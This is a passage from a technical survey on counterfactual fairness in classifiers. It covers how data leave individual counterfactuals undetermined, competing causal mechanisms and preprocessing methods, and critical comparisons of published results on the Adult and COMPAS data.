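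The more categories a feature has, the more counterfactual probabilities the data leave undetermined. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, prove that when all observed variables are discrete, a U with finitely many values can reproduce every possible counterfactual distribution. For a single feature that depends only on the group and its own noise, U needs one value for each way of assigning a category to each group. With two groups, that makes four kinds of people for a binary feature and sixteen for a feature with four categories. The joint distribution of X₀ and X₁ for a feature with k categories has k² − 1 free probabilities. The data fix k − 1 of them in each group, which leaves (k − 1)² open, or one for the pass mark and nine for a feature with four categories.

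### Continuous features rest on an assumption too

In the earlier test example, the single counterfactual score of 74 comes from the additive form of the equation, but a different form can fit the same data, as Plečko and Bareinboim's two models showed. De Lara objects that additive models look general but determine every counterfactual in advance. These models always preserve a person's rank within the group, which Plečko and Meinshausen also assume.

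The additive assumption is partly testable. Adding a constant shifts a distribution without stretching it, so scores must be equally spread out in both groups. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 in group 0 and 5 in group 1, no additive model with the same noise distribution in both groups fits the data. A designer can still assume that ranks are preserved, though the data provide no evidence for or against this. Under that assumption, a student 4 points above the mean in group 1 would have been 8 points above the mean in group 0.

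Continuous features have unique counterfactuals only because the designer has assumed a functional form. The ambiguity is easier to see with discrete features, because the usual functional forms no longer produce a single counterfactual value.

### Monotonicity

For a binary feature, assuming monotonicity is enough to determine q. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) restates the monotonicity condition that Tian and Pearl used in 2000. Under this condition, if the pass rate is at least as high in group 0 as in group 1, no individual would pass in group 1 but fail in group 0. The share 0.4 − q is then zero, so q = 0.4. The student who failed in group 1 would have passed in group 0 with probability 1/3. The classifier Ŷ = X flips for 20 per cent of students, and the reversed rule flips for 80 per cent.

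One mechanism with this property draws U uniformly between 0 and 1, and the student passes if U is at most 0.6 in group 0 or at most 0.4 in group 1. Students with U between 0.4 and 0.6 pass only in group 0, and they make up a third of those who fail in group 1. Preserving ranks gives the same result when many people share the same value. A failed student in group 1 could be anywhere in the bottom 60 per cent, and only those in the top third of that range would have passed in group 0.

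Monotonicity is plausible if belonging to group 1 disadvantages everyone, as in the equation that subtracts 8 points from every score. It is less plausible if some students in group 1 pass only because of a support programme closed to group 0. Data can sometimes refute monotonicity. If group 1 has the higher pass rate in one region, and group membership does not affect where people live, then some students there would pass only if they were in group 1. But finding no such region would not confirm the assumption, because every region could still have a few such students.

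### The Gumbel-max mechanism

Monotonicity has no obvious equivalent for features such as occupation, whose categories have no natural order. Oberst and Sontag, who study patients' states under different treatments, illustrate the problem with four categories. Their numbers could equally describe four occupations in two groups:

| Occupation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
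| Group 1 | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

A simple mechanism divides the line from 0 to 1 into one interval per occupation, each as long as that occupation's probability in the person's group, and draws U uniformly from the line. If the intervals are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, everyone in group 0 with occupation 2 has a U between 0.25 and 0.5, and in group 1 they would have occupation 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, they would have occupation 4 instead. The counterfactual therefore depends on the order of the intervals, even though the order doesn't affect the distribution of the data.

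Oberst and Sontag find the first of these answers unintuitive, because occupation 3 is rarer in group 1 and occupation 2 is equally common in both groups. They propose a condition called counterfactual stability. Let pⱼ be the probability of category j in the person's actual group and p′ⱼ its probability in the other group. A person observed in category i can move to category j only if

p′ⱼ/pⱼ > p′ᵢ/pᵢ,

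so that j has become more likely relative to i. For the four occupations, the ratios are 0, 1, 0.83 and 2.5. Someone with occupation 2 can therefore stay there or move to occupation 4, but cannot move to occupation 1 or 3.

The Gumbel-max mechanism satisfies this condition. It gives each category j its own random number gⱼ from the Gumbel distribution, which one can generate as −log(−log u) with u uniform between 0 and 1. The person's category is the one with the highest value of

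log P(X = j | A = a) + gⱼ.

In the counterfactual, the person keeps the same random numbers and only the probabilities change. Oberst and Sontag sample counterfactuals as follows:

1. Draw the highest total from a standard Gumbel distribution and assign it to the observed category.
2. Draw the totals of the other categories from Gumbel distributions shifted by their log-probabilities and cut off at that maximum.
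3. Subtract the log-probabilities to recover the random numbers.
4. Add the log-probabilities of the other group and pick the category with the highest new total.

*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) describes how to use this mechanism for the discrete variables in neural causal models that also contain images and other continuous data.

In the binary example, the mechanism gives the same answers as monotonicity. A student in group 1 passes if the random number for "pass" exceeds the one for "fail" by more than log 1.5, or about 0.41. In group 0, the difference only has to exceed −0.41. Any student who would pass in group 1 would therefore also pass in group 0, so q = 0.4. Oberst and Sontag prove more generally that stability implies monotonicity whenever both the feature and its cause are binary.

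With more categories, stability leaves much more open. Consider people with occupation 2 in group 0, and what each of four mechanisms implies for them in group 1:

| Mechanism | Stay in 2 | Move to 3 | Move to 4 | Share of group 0 who change occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Intervals in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 55% |
| Gumbel-max | 77% | 0% | 23% | 40% |
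| As few changes as possible | 100% | 0% | 0% | 30% |

The first mechanism violates stability. The other three satisfy it, but under one of them everyone in occupation 2 moves and under another everyone stays. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) notes that later work had found other stable mechanisms, and justifies Gumbel-max partly by its simplicity and wide use. Gumbel-max becomes the only option under a further assumption, named after Thurstone. The assumption is that each category has a fixed value, independent noise from a common distribution is added to each value, and the category with the highest sum is selected. This reasonably describes a consumer choosing between products, but it is less clear why the process that allocates people to occupations should work this way.

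Because data do not identify the mechanism, Lorberbom and Maddison (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, instead train one to optimise a chosen criterion, such as low variance in estimates of counterfactual treatment effects. They train it within a larger family of mechanisms that includes Gumbel-max. The learned mechanisms give lower variance than fixed ones, including on questions not seen in training. Low variance makes an estimate more precise under the chosen mechanism, but it is not evidence that people would have responded as the mechanism predicts. Optimisation also creates a risk in fairness assessments, because a designer could select the mechanism that makes a classifier look fairest. For the reversed rule, that designer would choose q = 0 and report a flip rate of zero.

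A well-chosen mechanism also cannot correct errors in the probabilities to which it is applied. Oberst and Sontag show this in a simulation of sepsis treatment, where they left the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status out of the model. The Gumbel-max counterfactuals suggested that a new treatment policy would have done better than the simulated physicians, but it did worse. When the researchers inspected individual patients, they found that the policy stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. A causal model of job applicants that omits an important feature could produce misleading counterfactuals in the same way.

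### Ordered categories and twin networks

Some categories do have a natural order, such as levels of education. For these, Vlontzos and colleagues propose a principle called counterfactual ordering. The analyst ranks both the causes and the outcomes. If a higher-ranked cause shifts probability from lower outcomes to higher ones in the population, it must never lower any individual's outcome. In the pass-mark example, with group 0 ranked above group 1, the principle is again equivalent to monotonicity, and the answers are 1/3 and 20 per cent.

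Vlontzos and colleagues compute counterfactuals with a twin network, an idea from Balke and Pearl. A twin network has two copies of the causal graph, one for the actual world and one for the counterfactual world, and the same latent variables feed into both. The analyst enters the observed facts in the first copy, sets the cause to its new value in the second, and reads off the probability of the outcome there. This replaces the separate abduction step, which takes a lot of computation because conditioning on the evidence makes initially independent variables dependent. In the deep version, a neural network takes the latent noise as an input, and constraints during training enforce the ordering. Vlontzos and colleagues report that estimates on medical and financial data were accurate with the constraints, but that the counterfactuals contradicted domain knowledge without them.

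With three or more levels, the ordering does not always determine the answer. Suppose that the shares of people with low, medium and high education are 20, 40 and 40 per cent in group 0, and 40, 40 and 20 per cent in group 1. If ranks are preserved, half of the people with low education in group 1 would have had medium education in group 0, and half of those with medium education would have had high education. Alternatively, half of the people with low education could have had high education, while everyone else stayed at the same level. Both cases satisfy the ordering, because nobody does worse in group 0, but 40 per cent of people change level in the first and only 20 per cent in the second. A classifier that admits only people with high education, or everyone with at least medium education, changes its decision for 20 per cent of people in both cases. One that admits only people with medium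 education changes its decision for 40 per cent in the first case and for nobody in the second.

Vlontzos and colleagues leave the analyst to decide whether the ordering is reasonable in a given field. They criticise earlier deep causal models for imposing no constraint that would make the counterfactuals unique. Without one, a network can fit the data perfectly and still return counterfactuals that depend on chance differences in training.

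### Bijective models

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues study a broad class of causal models in which, for given causes, each value of the noise corresponds to exactly one value of the variable. Many results about optimal fair predictors depend on this invertibility. The class includes models with additive noise or noise whose scale depends on the causes, and invertible transformations of additive models. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) describes such models as losing no information when they generate the data.

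Their simplest theorem assumes that the noise is independent of the causes. The data then identify a variable's counterfactuals if the variable strictly increases with the noise for every value of the causes, or strictly decreases for every value. The variable can be discrete, but the condition is then hard to meet. In the pass-mark example, the noise would have two values, and the higher one would mean a pass in both groups. The higher value would need a probability of 0.6 in group 0 and 0.4 in group 1, so the noise would not be independent of the group.

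The example has a bijective model if the direction of the mapping from noise to result may differ between the groups. One noise value has probability 0.6 and gives a pass in group 0 and a fail in group 1. The other has probability 0.4 and does the opposite. Everyone's result is then reversed in the other group, so q = 0, the failed student in group 1 would certainly have passed in group 0, and Ŷ = X flips for everyone. An analyst who required invertibility would therefore reach the opposite extreme from one who assumed monotonicity, and would judge the reversed rule perfectly fair.

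This solution works only if the feature's values have the same list of probabilities in both groups, in any order. With pass rates of 60 and 50 per cent, no bijective model exists. De Lara gives the example of a feature with two equally likely values in one group and three in the other. Some people with the same value must then have different counterfactuals.

Adding a small random number to a discrete feature to make it continuous does not help. If each failed student gets a random score in the lower part of a scale, a rank-preserving map returns exactly one counterfactual per student. But this random score, which is unrelated to the student, then determines which failed students would have passed in group 0.

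People also have several features, and Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues say it is unclear how to extend the monotonicity condition to variables with several dimensions. One can model the features one at a time in causal order, but this requires knowing the order.

### Matching groups by optimal transport

Another approach avoids structural equations and matches the two groups directly. Given the distribution of X in each group, optimal transport finds the joint distribution with the lowest average cost, where the analyst specifies the cost of changing one value into another. For a single continuous feature and squared distance, this matching preserves ranks. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) examines such matchings as models of counterfactuals. When a matching is deterministic, the probability that a person would have had the value x′ in the other group is either one or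 zero.

With categorical features, the analyst has to decide how far apart the categories are. If they are all equally far apart, transport keeps as many people as possible in their category. The result is q = 0.4 for the pass mark and, for occupation, the last row of the table. The answer can change if similar occupations are treated as closer together than dissimilar ones. The matching usually has to divide people who share a category, so it returns probabilities rather than a single counterfactual. De Lara, who worked on this approach earlier, reports that when there are several features, matching whole records does not necessarily respect the causal order among them, and may then correspond to no causal model with independent noise terms.

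### Choosing the joint distribution openly

De Lara's 2025 proposal observes that all these methods select a joint distribution of a person's features across the groups. Structural equations make this choice hard to see and change. Altering an equation may also change the distribution of X within a group, and then the model no longer fits the data. De Lara therefore separates what the data determine from what the analyst chooses.

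For each variable, the data determine an increasing function ψ that turns a standard normal number into a value of X with the right distribution in each group. For the pass mark, ψ returns a pass if the number exceeds −0.25 in group 0 or 0.25 in group 1. The analyst then chooses how the two normal numbers of one person, E₀ and E₁, depend on each other. In the simplest version, this is a single correlation ρ. The choice has no effect on the pass rates, but it determines all the counterfactual quantities in the example:

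| Correlation ρ | Share who pass in either group (q) | Chance that a failed student in group 1 would pass in group 0 | Flip rate of Ŷ = X | Flip rate of the reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 33% | 20% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 47% | 37% | 63% |
| 0 | 24% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| −0.5 | 16% | 73% | 68% | 32% |
| −1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

De Lara proves that such models, built variable by variable along the causal graph, can represent every structural causal model with independent noise terms, provided the dependence can take any form, not only a normal one. The analyst estimates ψ only once, for example with a neural network constrained to be increasing, and can then try many joint distributions with almost no extra computation. With structural equations, each new assumption about counterfactuals usually requires training a new model.

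With three groups, for example, the analyst cannot choose a correlation of −1 between every pair. If group 0's order is the reverse of both group 1's and group 2's, then groups 1 and 2 must have the same order. The method also assumes that the analyst knows the causal graph and that no hidden variable affects several of the observed ones.

De Lara showed how much the choice can matter by reanalysing data on American 401(k) pension plans to estimate how eligibility affects people's financial assets. If ranks are preserved, the effect is largest for the people who would have been wealthiest without eligibility. If ranks are reversed, the trend is the opposite. An earlier analysis of the same data had reported the first pattern without stating that it depends on assuming ranks are preserved.

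*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) develops a similar idea more abstractly by placing one probability measure directly on pairs of actual and counterfactual outcomes. In one of its examples, a fair coin is flipped once in each world. Under one measure, the actual flip fully determines the counterfactual flip. Another measure could make the two flips independent, and the coin would still be fair.

### What a claim of fairness is worth

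The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that untestable counterfactuals are metaphysical and that causal analysis should do without them. For fairness, this would mean giving up the individual criterion and keeping only comparisons between groups. De Lara replies that harm and individual fairness are defined by such counterfactuals, and adds that French law recognises fairness only at the individual level. De Lara thinks researchers should keep the concept but state and defend the joint distribution they use. Most papers on counterfactual fairness instead adopt additive noise by default. Kusner and colleagues acknowledged that many equations fit the same data, and some members of that group wrote another paper on satisfying fairness under several causal models at once.

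A fairness claim is more valuable the less it depends on the choice of joint distribution. The claim that Ŷ = X is unfair in the pass-mark example depends only on the pass rates and the absence of confounding, since at least 20 per cent of decisions flip under every joint distribution. A rule that ignores both the test result and the group is fair under every joint distribution. The claim that the reversed rule is fair holds only when q = 0, so making it requires believing that every student would get the opposite result in the other group, which hardly anyone would accept if the designer stated it openly.

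The designer still has a reason to favour it. As the previous section showed for unconfounded groups, an exactly fair classifier that uses only the record must give practically every person the same acceptance probability in both worlds. If q is above zero, some students pass in either group, some fail in either group, and some pass only in group 0. Fairness to the first kind of student requires equal acceptance probabilities for a pass in the two groups, fairness to the second requires equal probabilities for a fail, and fairness to the third requires the same probability for a pass in group 0 as for a fail in group 1. All four probabilities must therefore be equal, so the classifier cannot use the test result. Monotonicity, the more plausible assumption here, thus rules out every useful classifier that is exactly fair and uses only this result and the group.

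For this reason, a designer should fix the joint distribution before comparing classifiers, and justify the choice by what is known about how group membership affects the feature. Where such knowledge is missing, reporting the range of flip rates is more informative than reporting a single value. Some algorithms compute such ranges from data, and *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) applies them to measures of counterfactual fairness.

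## Predicting only from what group membership does not affect

Once a designer has chosen a causal model, the most direct way to build a fair classifier is to remove the influence of A from the inputs and train any classifier on what is left. If the inputs are the same in both worlds, the classifier gives the same score and the same label, however non-linear it is and whether it has two classes or ten. The jump at the threshold does no harm in this case, but it matters again if the inputs differ even slightly between the two worlds, as they usually do in practice.

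### Classifiers built on U

The safest inputs are observed features that do not descend from A, but there are usually few of them. In the Adult data set of census records, for example, the usual task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Counterfactually Fair Representation*, Zuo, Khalili and Zhang (2023) treat age, race and native country as unaffected by sex, and education, occupation, marital status, working hours and two other features as affected. A classifier restricted to the first three would have little information for predicting income, so designers usually add an inferred U.

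The 2017 algorithm produces a classifier if the loss is logistic. The designer fits the score function g to the sampled values of U by minimising the average of

−Y log g(U) − (1 − Y) log(1 − g(U)).

Any function of a known U is fair, so the guarantee holds for both logistic regressions and neural networks, with any threshold that is the same for everyone. It requires a causal model that gives the distribution of U given each record. The draws of U depend on x and a but not on Y, which can reduce accuracy. If U affects the outcome in ways that cannot be inferred from the record, each draw is a noisy substitute for the real U, and the fitted score typically responds too weakly to U.

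### Averaging the features of both worlds

Zuo and colleagues wanted to use the affected features as well. They construct new inputs in three steps:

1. Draw u from its distribution given the person's x and a.
2. Use u and the structural equations to compute the features that the person would have in every other group.
3. Combine the actual and counterfactual features with a symmetric function, such as the mean, whose result does not depend on the order of its arguments. The classifier receives this result together with u.

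In the earlier example of four students, P scored 66 in group 0 and would have scored 58 in group 1. R scored 58 in group 1 and would have scored 66 in group 0. Both have a mean of 62 and U = −4, so any classifier that uses only these two values treats them alike. Moving P to group 1 swaps the two scores being averaged, so the mean stays at 62.

Zuo and colleagues prove that every predictor trained on these inputs is counterfactually fair because, for a fixed u, the symmetric function receives the same set of features whichever group the person belongs to. The proof does not use linearity or squared loss, so it covers classifiers, but it assumes that the designer knows the true causal model and that u stays the same when A changes.

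The new inputs add no information beyond U, because in a known causal model U and A determine X, so the features from all the worlds together are a function of U alone. In the student example, the mean is 66 + U, so a sufficiently flexible classifier can learn at least as much from U as from the mean. A linear model can still benefit, because the mean may contain a useful non-linear function of U. In a synthetic test whose feature depends on the sine of one latent variable and the cosine of another, linear regression had a mean squared error of 0.47 with the new inputs and 0.79 with U alone. The total effect was zero in both cases.

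With real data, U is an estimate that rarely captures everything in x, so the actual features add information. But the symmetry then fails, because a network that starts from the counterfactual record will infer a slightly different u and will not reproduce the original x exactly. The two records therefore give different means.

A version of the method allows effects that the designer considers acceptable. If the designer accepts the effect of sex on education, for example, education keeps its observed value in both worlds, and only the other affected features go through steps 2 and 3. On the Adult data, this version raised accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

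### Removing group differences feature by feature

*On Learning and Testing of Counterfactual Fairness through Data Preprocessing* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes two procedures that do not require an explicit estimate of U. Both estimate the value a person's feature would have in each group, then average these values, weighting each by its group's share of the population.

The first, orthogonalisation, shifts each value by the difference between the group mean and the overall mean:

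x′ = x − E[X | A = a] + E[X].

The second, marginal distribution mapping, preserves ranks. It finds the person's rank within their own group, looks up the value at that rank in every group s, and averages the results:

x′ = Σₛ P(A = s) · Fₛ⁻¹(Fₐ(x)),

where Fₛ(x) is the share of group s with a value of at most x. The mapping treats each feature separately.

Let X = f(A, U), with U independent of A. Chen and colleagues prove that orthogonalisation makes the classifier fair if the derivative of f with respect to u does not depend on A, as with additive noise. The mapping requires only that the derivative have the same sign in every group. The theorem covers any learner that turns x′ into a probability and receives no other information about the person. Fairness is exact only with the true means and distributions. Estimating them leaves an error that shrinks as the sample grows.

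With additive noise, subtracting the group mean recovers U up to a constant, so every classifier that uses only the result is fair. This fails if the groups differ in spread, as in the earlier example, where scores are normally distributed with standard deviations of 10 in group 0 and 5 in group 1. Subtracting the group means (orthogonalisation) still gives both groups the same mean and removes any linear correlation with A, so a linear regression on the adjusted scores x′ gives both groups the same average prediction. But a classifier that admits everyone at least 10 points above the mean accepts 16 per cent of group 0 and 2 per cent of group 1.

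Even the linear regression is fair only on average here. If ranks are preserved, the earlier student's lead over the group mean changes from 4 points to 8, and the prediction changes with it. With groups of equal size, marginal mapping places this student 6 points above the mean in either group, and acceptance rates are then equal at every threshold. As Chen and colleagues increased the spread of one group's incomes in simulated loan applications, a method based on shifting means became unfair, while marginal mapping remained fair.

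### Where the mapping fails

Chen and colleagues write that the mapping also works for discrete features once one redefines U. The pass-mark example contradicts this. With pass rates of 60 and 40 per cent and groups of equal size, the formula gives these values of x′:

| Test result | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pass | 1 | 1 |

A failed student in group 1 has a rank of 0.6. Members of group 0 at that rank have passed, so the average is 0.5. If a classifier's threshold on x′ is above 0.5, it admits exactly the students who passed, and at least 20 per cent of decisions flip. If the threshold is between 0 and 0.5, it admits all of group 1 but only 60 per cent of group 0, and 40 per cent of decisions flip. The proof works only if U can be recovered from a person's rank, which isn't possible here because everyone who fails in the same group has the same rank.

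Orthogonalisation does no better on this feature. It turns fail and pass into −0.1 and 0.9 in group 0, and into 0.1 and 1.1 in group 1. The transformed feature has zero correlation with A, but each of its four values occurs in only one group, so a decision tree could recover A perfectly.

Mapping each feature separately can also leave group differences in how the features relate to one another. Suppose two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.8 in one group and −0.8 in the other. Even after the mapping, a classifier that accepts everyone above the median on both features accepts about 40 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. This difference is visible in the data and shows that the theorem's assumptions do not hold.

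### Making the data orthogonal to A

*Counterfactual Fairness Through Transforming Data Orthogonal to Bias* (Chen and Zhu, 2024) addresses sensitive attributes that are continuous or come in groups, such as family income and parental education. Its algorithm makes every feature uncorrelated with every sensitive attribute while changing the feature table as little as possible, measured by the sum of squared changes. An optional step compresses the table into fewer dimensions. Without this step, the result for a single attribute A is the residual from a linear regression of each feature on A. For a binary A, this is the feature minus its group mean, which is the same as orthogonalisation apart from a constant.

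Their theorem states that a predictor is fair if X and A are uncorrelated and jointly normal. The proof explicitly treats a binary prediction, so the theorem is meant to cover classifiers. However, a group variable with two values cannot be normally distributed, so the theorem does not apply to the binary race and sex variables in the experiments. The proof also wrongly infers from the independence of X and A that A affects nobody's features. As a counterexample, let U and A be independent standard normal variables, with X = U when A is positive and X = −U when A is negative. X and A are then independent and jointly normal, but reversing the sign of A reverses the sign of everybody's X. The conclusion does hold, even without normality, if X is a linear function of A plus independent noise, because the residual is then the noise itself.

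In *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) extend marginal mapping to repeated decisions, such as which patients in an opioid programme receive a live call from a counsellor each week. Instead of assuming additive noise, they make the weaker assumption that each variable strictly increases with its own noise. They bound the unfairness at each step and note that estimation errors can leave some information about A in the processed data.

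### Three ways of averaging over an uncertain U

When several values of U fit a person's record, the designer has to combine them into one decision. One can average U and compute a single score, compute a score for each value and average the scores, or compute a label for each value and take the majority. For a linear regression, averaging the inputs and averaging the predictions give the same number. For a classifier, the results can differ. Suppose that the score is 1/(1 + e^(−U)), the threshold is 0.5, and each of two applicants has three equally likely values of U:

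| Possible values of U | Score at the average U | Average score | Majority of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, 2.5 | 0.54: admit | 0.49: reject | reject |
| −1, −1, 5 | 0.73: admit | 0.51: admit | reject |

Averaging U gives the most weight to extreme values, while taking the majority decision does not account for how extreme they are. Kusner and colleagues average the scores, which is the natural choice if the score should be a probability. The designer should state which method is used because it affects who is admitted.

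None of these methods makes the classifier fair if the counterfactual record implies a different distribution of U. Take the monotone mechanism for the pass mark, with its cut-offs for U of 0.6 in group 0 and 0.4 in group 1. Low values of U mean high ability there, and suppose that a student graduates with probability 1 − U:

| Record | Possible values of U | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, pass | 0 to 0.6 | 0.7 |
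| Group 0, fail | 0.6 to 1 | 0.2 |
| Group 1, pass | 0 to 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Group 1, fail | 0.4 to 1 | 0.3 |

At a threshold of 0.5, all three methods admit exactly the students who passed. The classifier built on U therefore makes the same decisions as the raw rule Ŷ = X, and 20 per cent of them flip when A changes. The total effect on the average score is 0.16. The fairness proofs keep u fixed while A changes, but a school that received the counterfactual record would have to infer U again from it. Better averaging would not solve the problem, because in this model no useful classifier that sees only the record is exactly fair.

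### How an inferred U reveals the group

The last table also shows how averages of U can reveal A. The true U is independent of group membership, but the four average scores are all different, so each one identifies the group. A classifier trained on these averages can learn to use group membership wherever it helps to predict Y. Training on single random draws of U avoids this at the group level, because the draws have the same distribution in both groups if the causal model is right. An individual's draws would still change if their record changed.

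A wrong causal model can also cause leakage, as it did with the law school residuals, which differed between groups. One proposed remedy adds a training penalty that pushes the distribution of U given X = x to be similar in every group. Kusner and colleagues object that such similarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness. In the example of the four students, the penalty would pull together the inferred abilities of P and S, who have the same score, and so remove the correction for group 1's disadvantage. Requiring U to be independent of A in the whole population is different, because the causal model already assumes this.

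Proofs about learned representations often assume no leakage. *Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness* (2022) uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a few latent numbers from which it can reconstruct the record. The paper separates the latent numbers that represent A from the rest and proves that any predictor using only the rest is fair. The proof assumes "perfect representation learning", so it gives little assurance that a predictor built on a network trained on limited data is fair.

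In synthetic classification tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that a classifier using only U and one using the representation of Zuo and colleagues both had a total effect of zero when given the true U and the true counterfactual features. Unfairness tended to grow as they added more random noise to these inputs. Both classifiers also made larger errors than one that averages a person's actual and counterfactual predictions. X is a linear function of A and U in these tasks, so the averaged features add no information to U. The differences in accuracy must therefore come from how well the nearest-neighbour learner uses its inputs.

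Tian, Wang and colleagues argue in *Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables* (2024) that a latent variable inferred from the data remains correlated with A, so predictions based on it are still influenced by A. Their method, EXOC, adds two latent variables. The first is a cause of both A and Y, such as the geographic origin of a population, and so does not descend from A. The second descends from Y, and training penalises the distance between the two latent variables. A larger penalty weight favours fairness over accuracy. On a synthetic version of the Adult data, doubling the weight reduced accuracy from 0.765 to 0.746 and the distance between actual and counterfactual predictions from 1.54 to 1.18.

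EXOC has weaker theoretical support than the other methods. Tian and colleagues derive bounds on the change in the outcome for a linear model with normally distributed variables. They argue that the bound is usually smaller with the auxiliary variable, assuming that the direct effect of A outweighs the random variation. For general functions, they expect an improvement but do not prove one, and they prove nothing about a classifier's labels.

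### Results on the Adult data and two other data sets

Four of these studies report results on the Adult data. Their fairness measures differ, so one can compare the last column only within a study:

| Study and sensitive attribute | Classifier | Accuracy | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues, sex | No fairness constraint | 0.817 | 0.229 |
| | U and non-descendants | 0.786 | set to 0 |
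| | Fair representation | 0.793 | 0.016 |
| Tian and colleagues, race | All features | 0.791 | 6.99 |
| | Inferred latent variable only | 0.727 | 1.62 |
| | EXOC | 0.748 | 1.58 |
| | Same prediction for everyone | 0.724 | 0 |
| Chen and colleagues, sex and race | All features | 0.761 | 0.278 |
| | Orthogonalisation | 0.755–0.759 | 0.023–0.028 |
| | Marginal mapping | 0.757–0.760 | 0.002 |
| Chen and Zhu, sex | Data orthogonal to A | 0.760–0.766 | 0.053–0.060 |

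The loss of accuracy is larger than it looks, because about 76 per cent of people in the full data set earn no more than $50,000, and a classifier that predicts this for everyone is therefore about 76 per cent accurate. Tian and colleagues' latent-variable classifier beats such a constant prediction by only 0.3 percentage points. With a second causal model, the accuracy of Zuo and colleagues' U-based classifier falls from 78.6 to 76.0 per cent, about the level of a constant prediction, while that of the fair representation stays at 79.5 per cent.

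Zuo and colleagues assume that the U-based classifier has a total effect of zero because U does not descend from A in the causal model. Their own inputs also contain U and still have a total effect of 0.016, so inferring U again from the counterfactual record might well produce a non-zero effect for the U-based classifier too. If 0.016 is an average difference in scores, the bound from the discussion of thresholds allows up to 36 per cent of labels to flip when the density of scores is at most 2.

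Tian and colleagues use the Wasserstein-1 distance to compare the whole distribution of predictions under different values of A, so their measure misses individual changes that cancel out. The distance of 1.62 for their latent-only classifier is still evidence of leakage, since a perfectly inferred latent variable would give zero. The reported distances cannot have been computed from ordinary probabilities, because the Wasserstein-1 distance between two distributions of probabilities is at most 1.

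Chen and colleagues draw each label at random from the score, which helps explain their low accuracy. They measure unfairness as the average difference between a person's scores in different groups. They generate the counterfactual features by marginal mapping, which favours classifiers trained on mapped features. A second measure compares each person with people of similar rank in other groups and takes the largest gap in scores. On this measure, unfairness is 0.75 to 0.77 for marginal mapping, 0.72 to 0.74 for orthogonalisation and 0.92 for the unrestricted classifier. Chen and colleagues conclude that probably none of the methods is counterfactually fair on the Adult data.

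Accuracy fell less on a set of 203,656 loan applications to a financial technology company, with four groups defined by sex and age. Marginal mapping reduced accuracy only from 0.875 to 0.874 and the average difference in scores from 0.039 to below 0.001, though there was little unfairness to remove. On the COMPAS data, used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend within two years, the difference fell from 0.227 to 0.003 and accuracy from 0.574 to 0.561.

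Chen and Zhu report that their method combines accuracy and fairness better than its competitors, but their Adult comparison lists some values incorrectly. The differences they give for marginal mapping, 0.028 and 0.023, are those Chen and colleagues reported for orthogonalisation. The correct values for marginal mapping were 0.0020 and 0.0022, about 25 times lower than those of Chen and Zhu's own method. The accuracies they list for orthogonalisation, 0.736 and 0.715, are actually its largest gaps in scores. On the COMPAS data, their method and orthogonalisation have almost the same unfairness, about 0.006, which is to be expected because both subtract group means.

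## Averaging the predictions for the actual and the counterfactual person

The methods in the previous section change a classifier's inputs. A designer can also leave a trained classifier unchanged, run it on a person's actual record and on the counterfactual one, and average the two scores. Zhou and colleagues prove that this average is the best score any counterfactually fair classifier can give if U is independent of A and the causal model is invertible, so that each person has exactly one counterfactual. The proof covers regression with squared loss and classification with cross-entropy (the logistic loss used earlier).

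### The procedure

Let φ(x, a) be the trained classifier's estimate of the probability that Y = 1. Let π₀ and π₁ be the two groups' shares of the population, and let x₀ and x₁ be the features that one person would have in groups 0 and 1. One of these is the person's actual record. The procedure, called Plug-in Counterfactual Fairness, has three steps:

1. Use the causal model to compute the missing record.
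2. Run the classifier on both records, each with its own group, to get φ(x₀, 0) and φ(x₁, 1).
3. Report the fair score π₀φ(x₀, 0) + π₁φ(x₁, 1).

With more than two groups, the sum has one term per group. With more than two classes, the designer averages the probability of each class separately.

As with the averaged features in the previous section, the result is the same whichever of the two records we start from. Here, this is because each record's weight depends only on its group. It holds for any classifier φ, even a badly trained one, provided the counterfactual features are correct. It would not hold if the designer gave extra weight to the actual record. For example, if the classifier gives a person 0.8 in group 0 and 0.4 in group 1, and the actual record has a weight of 70 per cent, the person would score 0.68 as a member of group 0 and 0.52 as a member of group 1.

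The procedure needs no retraining, but it needs each person's group at prediction time, because the causal model cannot compute the counterfactual record without it.

### Why no fair classifier can do better

In an invertible model, U determines both the actual and the counterfactual record and can be recovered from either one. A fair classifier gives both records the same score, so its score is a function h(U). The designer can compute any such function from a single record. Finding the best fair classifier therefore means choosing the best h(u) separately for each value u.

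Among people with U = u, a share π₀ belongs to group 0 and a share π₁ to group 1, because U is independent of A. Write m₀ and m₁ for the probabilities that Y = 1 in these two groups at this u. The average probability is

m = π₀m₀ + π₁m₁,

and the expected cross-entropy of a common score h is

−m log h − (1 − m) log(1 − h).

Its derivative is zero at h = m. Squared loss has the same minimum, as in regression. By invertibility, an unconstrained optimal classifier would predict m₀ for the record (x₀, 0) and m₁ for the record (x₁, 1). Averaging those predictions therefore gives the best fair score.

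The average m is P(Y = 1 | U = u). A classifier trained on U alone with logistic loss, as in the 2017 algorithm, would learn the same function from unlimited data. In theory, averaging is therefore no more accurate than predicting from U, but in practice it can reuse an existing model.

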